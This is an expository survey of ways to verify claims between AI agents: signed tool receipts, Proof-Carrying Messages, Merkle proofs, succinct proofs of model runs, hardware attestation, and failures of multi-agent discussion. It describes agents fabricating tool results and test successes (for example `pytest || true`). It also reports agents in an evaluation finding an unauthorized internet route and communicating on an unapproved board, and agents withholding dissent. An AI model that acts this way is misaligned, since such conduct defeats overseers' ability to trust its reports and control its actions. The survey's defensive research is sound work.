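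Both teams could check the reports because they had the agents' tool calls. An agent that receives a message from another agent usually doesn't have them. It can authenticate the message, confirming who sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. But a false report will still pass if the sender is mistaken or has been manipulated by malicious text on a web page, because the report really does come from that sender. Asking for the sender's own log doesn't help much either. An agent that can invent a result can also invent a log entry, so the log has to come from a source other than the agent.

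### Who writes the record

The software that runs an agent's tools could provide a record to check the agent's claims against. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system called NabaOS in which the model can only request a tool call. The surrounding software makes the call and issues a signed receipt with the tool's name and digital fingerprints of its input and output. The model never sees the signing key, so it cannot produce a receipt for a search that never happened. A program then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If an email search returned three messages and the model reports five, the program flags the answer.

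In 1,800 artificial test cases, NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It added about 12 milliseconds per answer, whereas cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly can take minutes.

NabaOS signs and verifies receipts with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is acceptable inside one firm, but an agent at another firm would have to trust whoever runs the sender. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the signer keeps a private key and everyone else gets a matching public key that can verify signatures but not make them.

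### A refund request, step by step

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) uses such signatures in a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages. In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A also claims that Alice, an employee, approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that A fetched the order from a particular website. B is about to pay out money with only A's word that these claims are true.

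Under PCM, A works through a signing service that it does not control:

1. Before A uses a tool, it sends the proposed call to the service, which applies the operator's policy and records its decision. If the policy requires a person's approval, the service asks for it and records the answer.
2. A separate program called an executor can run the tool and report the result to the service. A can also run the tool and report the result itself. The service marks each result according to who reported it, and A cannot change the mark.
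3. A writes its message, attaches the records that support its claims, and asks the service to sign all of it. The service signs only in A's own name and adds the time and a one-time number. It does not check whether the claims are true.
4. B verifies the signature, the records and the approval without contacting A or the service. It also confirms that the message is addressed to B and that B has not already acted on it.

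B then gives each claim one of three verdicts. It marks the claim about the tests **proven** if an executor ran exactly the test command that A names and recorded a success. It marks the claim **unproven** if A attaches no evidence or if A itself reported the result. It marks the claim **failed** if the evidence fails verification or if the executor recorded a failure.

A claim also fails if the command could not have established it. For example, `pytest || true` runs a set of tests and reports success even if they fail. An executor could run this and truthfully record that the command succeeded, so PCM rejects any command outside a narrow list of forms.

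B rejects the whole message if any claim has failed. If a claim is merely unproven, B can still read the message but should treat that claim as resting only on A's word. An honest agent's message therefore isn't rejected just because its evidence was lost. When Ghosh stripped the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

### Finding one record among a million

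The signing service keeps its records in an append-only log, meaning it can add entries but should never change or remove them. B receives only a few of these records and needs to know that they come from the log. PCM borrows its method for checking this from *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

The method uses hashes, which are digital fingerprints of fixed length. The log hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The service signs the root together with the number of records. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven records, whose hashes are a, b, c, d, e, f and j. Writing H for the hash function, the log computes

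g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d), i = H(e, f)

k = H(g, h), l = H(i, j)

root = H(k, l)

To prove that the fourth record is in the log, A sends B the record and the hashes c, g and l. B hashes the record to get d and combines it with c to get h. B then combines h with g to get k, and k with l to get the root. If this matches the root that the service signed, the record is in the log. If A had altered the record, d would be different, and so would every hash that B computed from it.

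This list of hashes is called an inclusion proof. Each additional hash doubles the number of records that a proof can cover, so a log of n records needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes, which take 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a log of a billion needs at most 30. The complete messages are larger because they also contain the records and signatures. In Ghosh's tests, a typical message with one claim took 4 to 6 kilobytes, and B could verify it in about a millisecond.

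A similar proof shows that an older version of the log is the unchanged beginning of the current one. This exposes an operator who rewrites old records, provided somebody kept the earlier root. But Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could show different people different histories, each of them consistent, so readers have to trust the log. Independent witnesses, which are optional in PCM, can reduce the risk by signing a root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen.

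### Approvals that can only shrink

Alice's approval also comes with a signed record, called a grant. The service issues it only after she has approved its exact terms: A may request refunds on order 81, of up to $200 each, for one hour. B compares these terms with the request. Ghosh's demonstration runs through several variations:

| What A sends | Result |
|---|---|
| $120 on order 81, with Alice's approval | B accepts, with the approval proven |
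| The same, plus a claim without evidence that the tests passed | B accepts, with the test claim unproven |
| The $120 request with one altered record | B rejects |
| $500 on order 81, with the same approval | B rejects |
| A request to sign a message in B's name | The signing service refuses |

In this example, Alice did not let A pass the approval on. If she had, A could have asked the service for a second grant that let agent C request up to $150 on order 81 for half an hour. The service would refuse a limit of $250, a different order or a later expiry, and it would also refuse to drop the condition about the order number. Every request that the new grant allows must be one that the old grant already allowed:

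requests allowed to C ⊆ requests allowed to A

The service checks this before it signs, and the receiver checks the whole chain again. Ghosh simulated a faulty service by signing 11 invalid grants with the service's key, and the receiver rejected all of them.

Agents name their own tool calls, so a call's name can misrepresent what a person approved. In an early draft of PCM, an agent could ask Alice to approve reading a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and cite her answer as approval of a refund. PCM now requires linked records of what the agent proposed, what the service asked Alice, and how she answered. B can also have the verifier check that the approved action matches the current request.

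The $200 limit applies to each request separately. PCM stops B from acting twice on the same message, but A could send two different messages for $120 each, and both would satisfy the grant. To keep the total below $200, B's refund system would have to add up the payments, or Alice would have to approve a single numbered request that B pays only once. Alice also can't withdraw a grant early, so the service limits grants to 24 hours.

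### What the protocol caught

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of them false, based on tool calls that a program actually ran, including software tests, web fetches, file changes and approvals. Some of the false messages cited events that never happened, and others used edited records, repeated old messages, widened a grant or disguised a web address. PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. In all 10, the evidence was genuine but out of date. In five, the tests had passed but failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, someone had overwritten the file that A claimed to have written.

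Ghosh also modelled six protocols that developers already use:

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| A signed card identifying the sender (A2A 1.0) | 712 |
| The sender's signature and the address (uAgents) | 702 |
| The sender's signature, with a check for repeats (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Whether the cited records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed permission for a purchase (Verifiable Intent) | 509 |
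| Signed permission for a purchase (AP2) | 504 |
| PCM | 10 |

The SCITT result shows that a log is not enough to verify a claim. SCITT confirms that a record exists but has no rule connecting the record to the claim, so a sender can attach a genuine record to a false statement. A receiver that combined SCITT, AP2 and RFC 9421 would still have accepted 365 of the false messages.

The comparison's design favours PCM, however. Ghosh designed the protocol, built the benchmark and chose the kinds of lies. Ghosh based the six protocol models on published specifications rather than the protocols' own software, and added them after seeing PCM's results. The two purchase protocols were not designed to show whether a test passed, but 450 of the false messages concerned tests, websites or files.

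PCM also benefited from an earlier run, in which it accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Ghosh fixed several of the faults this revealed, expanded the benchmark and ran it again. The final figure therefore measures how well PCM handles attacks its designer had thought of. Someone else's attacks would be a harder test.

Two of the four hypotheses Ghosh wrote down beforehand failed. One was that PCM would accept no false messages. The other was that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims with independent evidence, but it proved only 76 of 78. In the other two cases, an agent reached a website that returned "page not found". The executor recorded an error, so PCM rejected the agent's true claim that it had reached the site.

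### Receipts from the other end

In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that an agent calls writes the record of the call. If A fetches an order from a website, the website signs a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of what A sent and received. It encrypts the receipt so that only A's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. The owner can later look up A's receipts and verify them. Neither the agent nor the firm running it can forge a receipt without the website's key.

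This removes the need to trust a signing service near the agent. It adds little overhead for the website, about half a millisecond of computing and half a kilobyte per call. But the website has to take part, and as of mid-2026 none did. Figuera acknowledges that websites have no reason to join until regulators require it or customers pay for it. The receipts are also meant for A's owner, so B could not use them to decide on a refund unless the owner decrypted them first. And a dishonest website could sign a false receipt, which the owner might notice only if other websites involved in the same action had no matching receipts.

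Wang (2026) notes in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* that most organizations run agents on several platforms, which differ in how much they record. Wang proposes one format for all of them, the action certificate. The system fills in the certificate at five points: when it decides whether the action may proceed, when it opens the record, when the agent states its assumptions, when a person approves, and when the outcome is known. Blocked actions also get a certificate.

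The certificate also states how far the approval could control the action. Some platforms can hold an action until a person answers, some rely on a separate program to enforce the decision, some run the action without any firm stop, and some only report what happened afterwards. A record that "Alice approved the refund" means much less if the money was sent before anyone could have stopped it.

Wang tested the system on 24 cases, each on four kinds of platform. It made the intended decision in all 96 runs, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58%. Wang has not released the cases, so others can't judge how hard they were. Some platforms record little, so only about 52% of the receipts the system expected existed. When Wang removed the part that protects certificates against alteration, the decisions stayed the same, so a system can decide well and still leave a record that nobody can rely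 on.

### True records and wrong conclusions

A signed record shows that something happened, but the situation may have changed since. B can refuse evidence older than, say, five minutes, but code can change in that time. Files are easier to check because B can hash its copy and compare the result with the hash in the record. For a later version, Ghosh has designed a stronger check that requires the sender to attach every record of its run since the event it cites. The signing service would identify the latest record, so the sender could not hide a failure by leaving out later records. This would add about a kilobyte per record and would still miss changes made by other agents. If B learns of a change after accepting a claim, it needs a record of what depended on that claim to know what to withdraw.

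A sender can also mislead by leaving records out. In PCM the sender chooses which records to attach, so a subagent could prove that it opened both years' accounts and omit the search that found the one-off gain. An inclusion proof would not reveal the omission, because it covers only the record it comes with. Figuera describes the same problem from the owner's side. If a log holds 20 matching receipts and its operator returns only 10, all 10 pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having websites publish to several logs.

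A signing service records only the calls that pass through it, so other actions never reach a log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation found an unauthorized route to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine reported that an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Signed records are therefore most useful when the operator also blocks every route around the signing service.

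The signing service is part of the trusted base. Anyone who obtains its key can invent records, messages and approvals, and B would accept them. Witnesses could expose a rewritten log, but they do not sign messages or grants. Ghosh recommends running the service under a different user, on a different machine or in a separately controlled system, so that whoever takes over the agent does not also get the key. The executors and tools must also be reliable, because a wrong database reading still gets a valid signature.

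Even a complete and accurate set of records may not support the conclusion. Some test programs report success when they have run no tests, so a claim that the tests passed can be "proven" even though nothing was tested. B has to decide beforehand which test commands it will accept.

These methods would help less with the margin report than with the refund. PCM can prove only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a certain file. It could prove that a subagent connected to the site that hosts the accounts, but not that the page listed a profit of 63. A receipt from the website could prove this if someone had saved the page, because the page's hash would match the receipt. Neither record would include the doubt about the 12.6, because the subagent never made a tool call about it. Wang's certificate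 has a place for an agent's assumptions, but the agent has to fill it in.

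## Proving a chain of computations without keeping it

Signed records can show which accounts a subagent opened, but not whether the agents calculated correctly from them. Checking the calculation normally requires obtaining the inputs and repeating the work. A succinct proof avoids this. It is a short piece of data showing that a stated program, run on a stated input, produced a stated output, and anyone can check it in far less time than the program took to run. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, checking it reveals nothing about the inputs the prover wants to keep private. For example, a firm could prove that its margin was above 10% without disclosing its profit.

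The certificates described earlier, such as the odd cycle of competing suppliers, show that an answer is right no matter how someone found it. A succinct proof shows only that a program was run as written, so if the program contains a mistake, the proof can be valid and the answer wrong.

### How a short proof can cover a long calculation

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main building blocks. One is a commitment, a short fingerprint of a set of numbers. The prover cannot change the numbers after committing to them, but can still prove statements about them. Another is the sumcheck protocol, which proves that a long list of numbers adds up to a stated total.

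Suppose a program adds four quarterly profits, 14, 15, 13 and 21, and reports 63. The prover commits to the four numbers and treats them as values of one formula:

g(x, y) = 14(1 − x)(1 − y) + 15(1 − x)y + 13x(1 − y) + 21xy

When x and y are each 0 or 1, g gives one of the four profits, but it also has a value for any other x and y. The check then runs as follows:

1. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 29 + 5x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and confirms that 29 + 34 = 63.
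2. The checker picks a random x, say 4. The prover now has to show that g(4, 0) and g(4, 1) add up to 29 + 5 × 4 = 49.
3. The prover sends g(4, y) = 10 + 29y. The checker confirms that 10 + 39 = 49 and picks a random y, say 3, which gives 97.
4. The prover uses the commitment to show that g(4, 3) really is 97.

A prover who claimed a total of 64 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the checker happens to pick that point, the prover must defend another false claim. Real systems pick from so many numbers (about 2¹²⁴ in one system described below) that hitting that point is very unlikely. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The prover can also compute the "random" picks from a hash of its own messages, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

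### Proofs about earlier proofs

In 2008, Paul Valiant proposed incrementally verifiable computation, in which a program keeps a short proof of everything it has done so far and updates it as it runs. Write sₜ for the program's state after t steps, F for the program's rule for taking one step, and πₜ for the proof at that point. Each new proof shows two things:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁), and the checker accepts πₜ₋₁ for sₜ₋₁

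The program can then delete the old state and the old proof. A reader who accepts the latest proof has reason to accept the one before it, and so on back to the start.

This argument has a gap because accepted proofs of false statements may exist, even though nobody could find one in a reasonable time. πₜ must therefore show that whoever produced it could also have produced an acceptable earlier proof, not just that such a proof exists. Chiesa and Tromer report in *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* that Valiant could not establish this from standard assumptions. Their own 2010 solution gives every prover a trusted device, such as a smartcard, that signs each input together with fresh random numbers. More recent constructions don't need the device and rely on the difficulty of Learning with Errors, a well-studied mathematical problem.

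Chiesa and Tromer also extended the idea from one program to many parties who do not trust one another. In proof-carrying data, a system's designer writes a rule that every step must obey, and every message comes with a proof that the sender's step and all the steps before it obeyed the rule. The parties don't need to know the whole computation in advance, and they exchange only the messages they would have sent anyway. The length of a new proof depends slightly on the sender's own work and hardly at all on earlier work.

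### A chain of three agents

Suppose a public registry publishes firms' accounts as signed data files, so that ordinary programs can do every step of the margin calculation. The designer requires that each agent run one of three published programs and that each of its inputs have either the registry's signature or a proof that the checker accepts.

| Agent | Receives | Proves | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
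| Extractor | Signed accounts for both years | It ran the extraction program on files signed by the registry and got 48, 400, 63 and 420 | Four figures and proof 1 |
| Calculator | Four figures and proof 1 | It ran the division program on these figures and got 12% and 15%, and proof 1 is valid | Two margins and proof 2 |
| Writer | Two margins and proof 2 | It ran the comparison program on these margins and got "The reported operating margin rose from 12% to 15%", and proof 2 is valid | The sentence and proof 3 |

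The investor runs the checker once, on the sentence and proof 3, using the published rule and the registry's public key. The investor doesn't need the accounts, the four figures or the first two proofs, so the agents can delete them. Every message also has to name the firm and the years, or the extractor could use another firm's accounts.

Anyone can recheck the result later, as with the SAT solvers' combined log, and here the file is small. But the proof doesn't store the deleted work it covers, so an investor can't use proof 3 to find out how the 63 was made up. Proof 3 also remains valid if the firm later corrects its accounts, because it concerns the files that the registry signed at the time. The investor therefore still needs a dependency record.

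### Facts that come from outside

This chain depends on the registry's signature. An agent that consults databases, specialists or people can follow every rule and still reach the wrong result because of one false answer. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, study how to prove such work without the checker repeating every query.

One of their solutions works for computations where a few false answers cannot change the result. Suppose a wrong conclusion requires at least 10% of the answers to be false. Then 44 random spot checks would miss all the false answers less than 1% of the time (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097). The prover must not know which answers the checker will look at, so the checker needs a secret key, and outsiders cannot check the proof. Goldwasser and Kalai show that this is hard to avoid, because a public checker that makes no random choices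 needs either many queries or long public settings. The method does not suit the margin calculation, where a single false figure can change the conclusion.

Goldwasser and Kalai's other solution is to have each source sign its answers, as the registry does above. The proof then includes a check of every signature. Anyone can verify the proof without contacting the sources, even if they no longer exist, and no matter how much depends on one answer. They prove that this method works but have not built it. A mistake in the registry's file would still reach the investor with a valid proof.

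### Certificates for actions and decisions

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes using succinct proofs to show, before an agent acts, that its action obeys a policy. The operator writes the policy in formal logic, and a compiler turns it into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "And" becomes addition, "or" becomes multiplication, and "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².

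Alice's permission to refund up to $200 on order 81 would become

(order − 81)² + r

where r is 0 if the amount is at most 200 and 1 otherwise. A refund of $120 on order 81 gives 0, so it is allowed. A refund of $500 on order 81 gives 1, and one of $120 on order 83 gives 4. The agent attaches a proof that the expression for its action equals 0, and the receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails. The agent can keep some of the data behind the proof private. The certificate also identifies the policy, the compiler version and the approved settings for the checker, so an agent cannot substitute a weaker policy.

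Gabbay has not yet reported how long such proofs take to produce. A certificate does not show that the policy is sensible or that the compiler translated it correctly.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, focus more on when the justification was made. In their design, an AI system returns an answer, such as a tax calculation, with a formal proof that the answer follows from signed inputs under published rules. The organization using the answer has independent programs check the proof. It then commits to the question, rules, answer, proof, time and checker version on an append-only ledger before acting on the answer. It shows the proof only if audited.

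The organization therefore cannot act first and write the justification later. But this design uses ordinary formal proofs, like those written in a proof assistant, and the organization must keep each one until an auditor asks for it. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving vehicles and recommendations. Their work does not cover free-form prose, or whether the inputs are authentic and the rules correct.

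### What it costs to prove a model's run

The three agents above ran ordinary programs. If an agent is a language model, the proof has to cover the billions of calculations inside the model. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took 21.8 seconds to prove a single run of GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. Systems from late 2026 can prove runs of much larger models.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete replies from models with about 30 billion parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The table compares both with zkLLM, a 2024 system, and with figures from the company Attestable. Each system ran on a single graphics processor.

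| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | 19 MB |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the hardware, input lengths and security levels differ. Attestable also has not published its code. Still, progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,024-token request, averaged over a batch.

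Proving is still much slower than running the model, mainly because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run, and FlashProve uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much processor time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. The price is less forbidding. Solberg puts a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so a million tokens in requests of that size would cost about $16. Checking one proof takes 17 to 19 seconds on an ordinary processor.

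Length is a bigger obstacle for agents. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Sable's longest reported proof covers 16,384, whereas the lead agent in Anthropic's research system had a context window of 200,000 tokens in 2025. *VET Your Agent* (2025) adds that these methods prove one run of one fixed program, while an agent combines many model calls with tools and sometimes people. Proof-carrying data could in principle link the separate proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) links proofs within a single model. It proves each layer separately and uses a hash of each layer's output to tie it to the next. It does not combine the proofs into one, so the reader has to check every layer's proof.

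Sable and FlashProve both prove runs of a modified model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which tiny rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. In Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider therefore has to serve the modified model to get exact proofs. Sable's proofs also leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden.

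Checking only part of the run takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. But a check of one path can miss a change made elsewhere. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random samples of an unmodified model's run. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation on every reply and still pass.

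### Trusting a chip instead

Hardware attestation shows which program ran and requires much less computation than generating a proof. A processor with this feature runs the program in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or change. It then signs a hash of the program and the output with a key traceable to the manufacturer. The reader checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The processor runs the model as usual, so nobody has to translate billions of operations into a proof.

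The same method can work for a chain of agents. If the writer's approved program rejects any input without a valid signature from the calculator's chip, and the calculator's program requires one from the extractor's chip, the investor needs to check only the last signature.

The two methods, however, require the reader to trust different things. A succinct proof depends on mathematical assumptions and on correct checking software. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, but the fast checker people would normally use has no such proof. Attestation depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through its power use or timing. It is therefore a reasonable choice when both sides already trust the manufacturer, but a poor one if the manufacturer or an attacker with access to the machine has something to gain.

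Attested chips and succinct proofs can also be combined. The chip could sign the output of each model call, and the proof could take that signed output as an external input and cover only the arithmetic and policy checks around it. This would avoid having to prove the model's run, but the result would depend on the chip as well as the cryptography.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the provider proves every model call behind the margin report, the investor knows that a particular model, given a particular prompt, wrote "The business has become more profitable." The proof is evidence that the sentence is true only to the extent that the model is generally accurate. The model may have reasoned badly, or the prompt may have left out the note about the 12.6.

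Ticong points out that customers need to get the model's fingerprint from a trusted source other than the provider to verify the model's identity, and that FlashProve's main test checked only one token of each reply. Song's system does not verify that what tools return is true. Its first version also excludes compaction and reasoning summaries written by other models, unless the provider commits to those models separately. Without that commitment, a proof could cover an agent's final reply but not the summary it was based on.

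The proof can only enforce a rule that a program can check. For example, a program could check that an agent opened the notes to both years' accounts if the registry signs each download, but not that the agent read them carefully.

Some useful rules do fit this format. Chiesa and Tromer suggest labeling data by how confidential it is and proving that each label is valid. A designer could treat doubts in the same way, by requiring each outgoing message to include every doubt listed in the incoming one, either marked as open or with the evidence that is supposed to settle it. Once a subagent had listed its doubt about the 12.6, no later agent could drop it and still produce a valid proof. But a program cannot tell whether the subagent listed every doubt in its working notes. A model could read the notes and decide, but a proof of that model's run would show only what it decided, not whether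 it was right.

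## Judging a conclusion when the evidence is divided among agents

In the margin example, one subagent saw both the profit of 63 and the signs of a one-off gain, so it had a doubt to report. Suppose instead that the lead agent has one subagent read last year's income statement (profit of 48 on revenue of 400), another read this year's (63 on 420), and a third read the notes for both years. The only one-off item in the notes is this year's sale of a warehouse at a gain of 12.6. The second subagent has no reason to doubt the 63, and the third has no reason to think the warehouse matters. The lead agent can therefore wrongly conclude that the business has become more profitable, even though no subagent withheld a doubt.

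Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), define what such a group knows. An agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every situation that the members' information leaves open when combined. If Wᵢ is the set of situations that agent i cannot rule out, the definitions are:

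- agent i knows P if P is true throughout Wᵢ
- the group has distributed knowledge of P if P is true throughout W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ

The three subagents have distributed knowledge that the margin without one-off gains stayed at 12%, although none of them knows it. Distributed knowledge is what agents would conclude if they pooled all their information and reasoned perfectly, and real agents often fall far short of this.

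### When each agent's evidence points the wrong way

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks. Everyone in a group receives shared facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also receives private facts. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. The facts they share make West City, across a bridge, and East Town, through a tunnel, look better than North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck.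 Ruling out either the bridge or the tunnel requires combining facts from two agents.

Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

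To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| A separate agent summarized each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Each agent shared one or two facts and a reason against the leading option, for two rounds, then voted | 80.0 | 72.7 |
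| Each agent's first message contained all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them. They failed because they agreed with one another before sharing their private facts. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents and by 0.6 with seven.

The exact figures may not carry over to current systems, because GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks and chose which ones to keep, and all the models date from 2025. Full disclosure is also easy when each agent has only a few facts. If research subagents sent the lead agent everything they had read, dividing the work would have little point. Exchanging a few facts and one objection is easier to adopt in such systems.

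*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller to decide which agent speaks next and what to ask it. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The controller combines these reports with signs of repetition and premature agreement into a score for the state of the discussion. It then challenges the leading answer, asks for clarification, requests new evidence or brings in a quiet agent. Challenges and requests for clarification go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and the other requests go to the agent that has spoken least.

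The system tries each possible move on a copy of the discussion and measures how much worse the controller's choice is than the best one. It rejects the choice if this gap exceeds a threshold taken from earlier discussions. With 99 earlier discussions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest gap. The gap in a new discussion of the same kind will then be at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

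Babu and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion on HiddenBench-style tasks, in tests of 12 models. But the guarantee covers the discussion score, not whether the answer is right. The system also has to try every move to measure the gap, so it could simply take the best one.

### Dissent that stays private

Agents may also reach the right answer and not say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model what happens then. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority repeats the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the correct answer. If nearly everyone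 starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who privately hold the right answer by

Λ = 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The correct minority grows only if Λ, its growth factor per round, is above 1. This requires c, the fraction of the time that agents withhold dissent, to be below γ / (γ + a), which is about 0.55 when a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6. With those values, the minority grows by 27% per round if c is 0.3 and shrinks by 28% per round if c is 0.8.

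In the main test, five agents chose between two job candidates by counting positive findings. Most agents could see four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger one, although the pooled findings favoured the stronger. In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could reveal one private finding. It gave its private answer in response to a separate query. Across nine models, the further a team's withholding rate was above that team's limit, the less discussion helped. Telling agents that the team valued agreement raised the withholding rate, and telling them to answer honestly lowered it. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a test of medical diagnosis, but it was not clear on a set of multi-step questions.

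To test cause and effect, Mansuri and colleagues replaced every public answer with the majority's, which nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Publishing the private answers instead helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models in this experiment already gave the same answers publicly and privately.

Reasoning before answering made the teams worse. In all six models tested both ways, discussion helped more when reasoning was switched off or set to its minimum. Reasoning models adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice.

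"Withholding" may be a misleading name for some of this behaviour. The measure also counts agents that changed their minds for good reasons. For the reasoning models, the shared findings supported the majority in most of the rounds counted, so these agents were following the evidence they could see. An instruction to speak up cannot help an agent that agrees with the majority because other agents have not shared the contrary findings.

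### What agreement is worth

Suppose five agents each answer a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 83.7%

If five agents all repeat one source that is right 70% of the time, their majority answer is also right 70% of the time. Independent agents that are each right 70% of the time do better, and the difference is larger when all five agree. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer from five independent agents is right with probability 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 98.6%. Agents that share one source always agree, so the probability that their unanimous answer is right is still 70%.

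Most teams fall between these extremes. A standard formula gives the number of independent agents that N correlated ones are worth when their estimates are averaged:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth 1.7 independent ones.

Discussion makes agreement harder to interpret. Suppose five independent agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they then talk until the minority gives in. They always end up unanimous, but they are right only 83.7% of the time, because the final answer is the one most of them started with. A reader who mistook this for independent agreement would expect them to be right 98.6% of the time. An operator should therefore save each agent's answer and its sources before the agents see one another's answers.

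### What discussion can add

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that agents cannot learn more about their evidence just by talking. Let E be the evidence they received at the start and Oᵗ everything they wrote in round t, with I measuring information as it did for summaries. If each round depends only on the messages from the round before, then

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ)

By the data processing inequality, a copy of a copy cannot contain details of the original that the first copy lacked. A vote preserves very little information, since a choice among K options carries at most log₂ K bits, or one bit for a yes/no vote. Like the argument about self-licensing, the inequality is a reason not to treat repeated approval as new support.

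Discussion can still help within this limit. The bound applies to all the messages together, so one agent can pass a fact to another and change the second agent's answer without raising the total. The bound also limits information but not calculation. The figures 63 and 420 determine the margin of 15%, but an agent still has to divide them. Agents can also learn from discussion which document they need to open, and once they open it, the bound no longer applies. Nor does it strictly apply to HiddenBench, where agents keep their private facts in view throughout.

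A step can merge two differently worded reports of the same fact without losing information. Shin therefore goes too far in stating that merging different messages always loses information.

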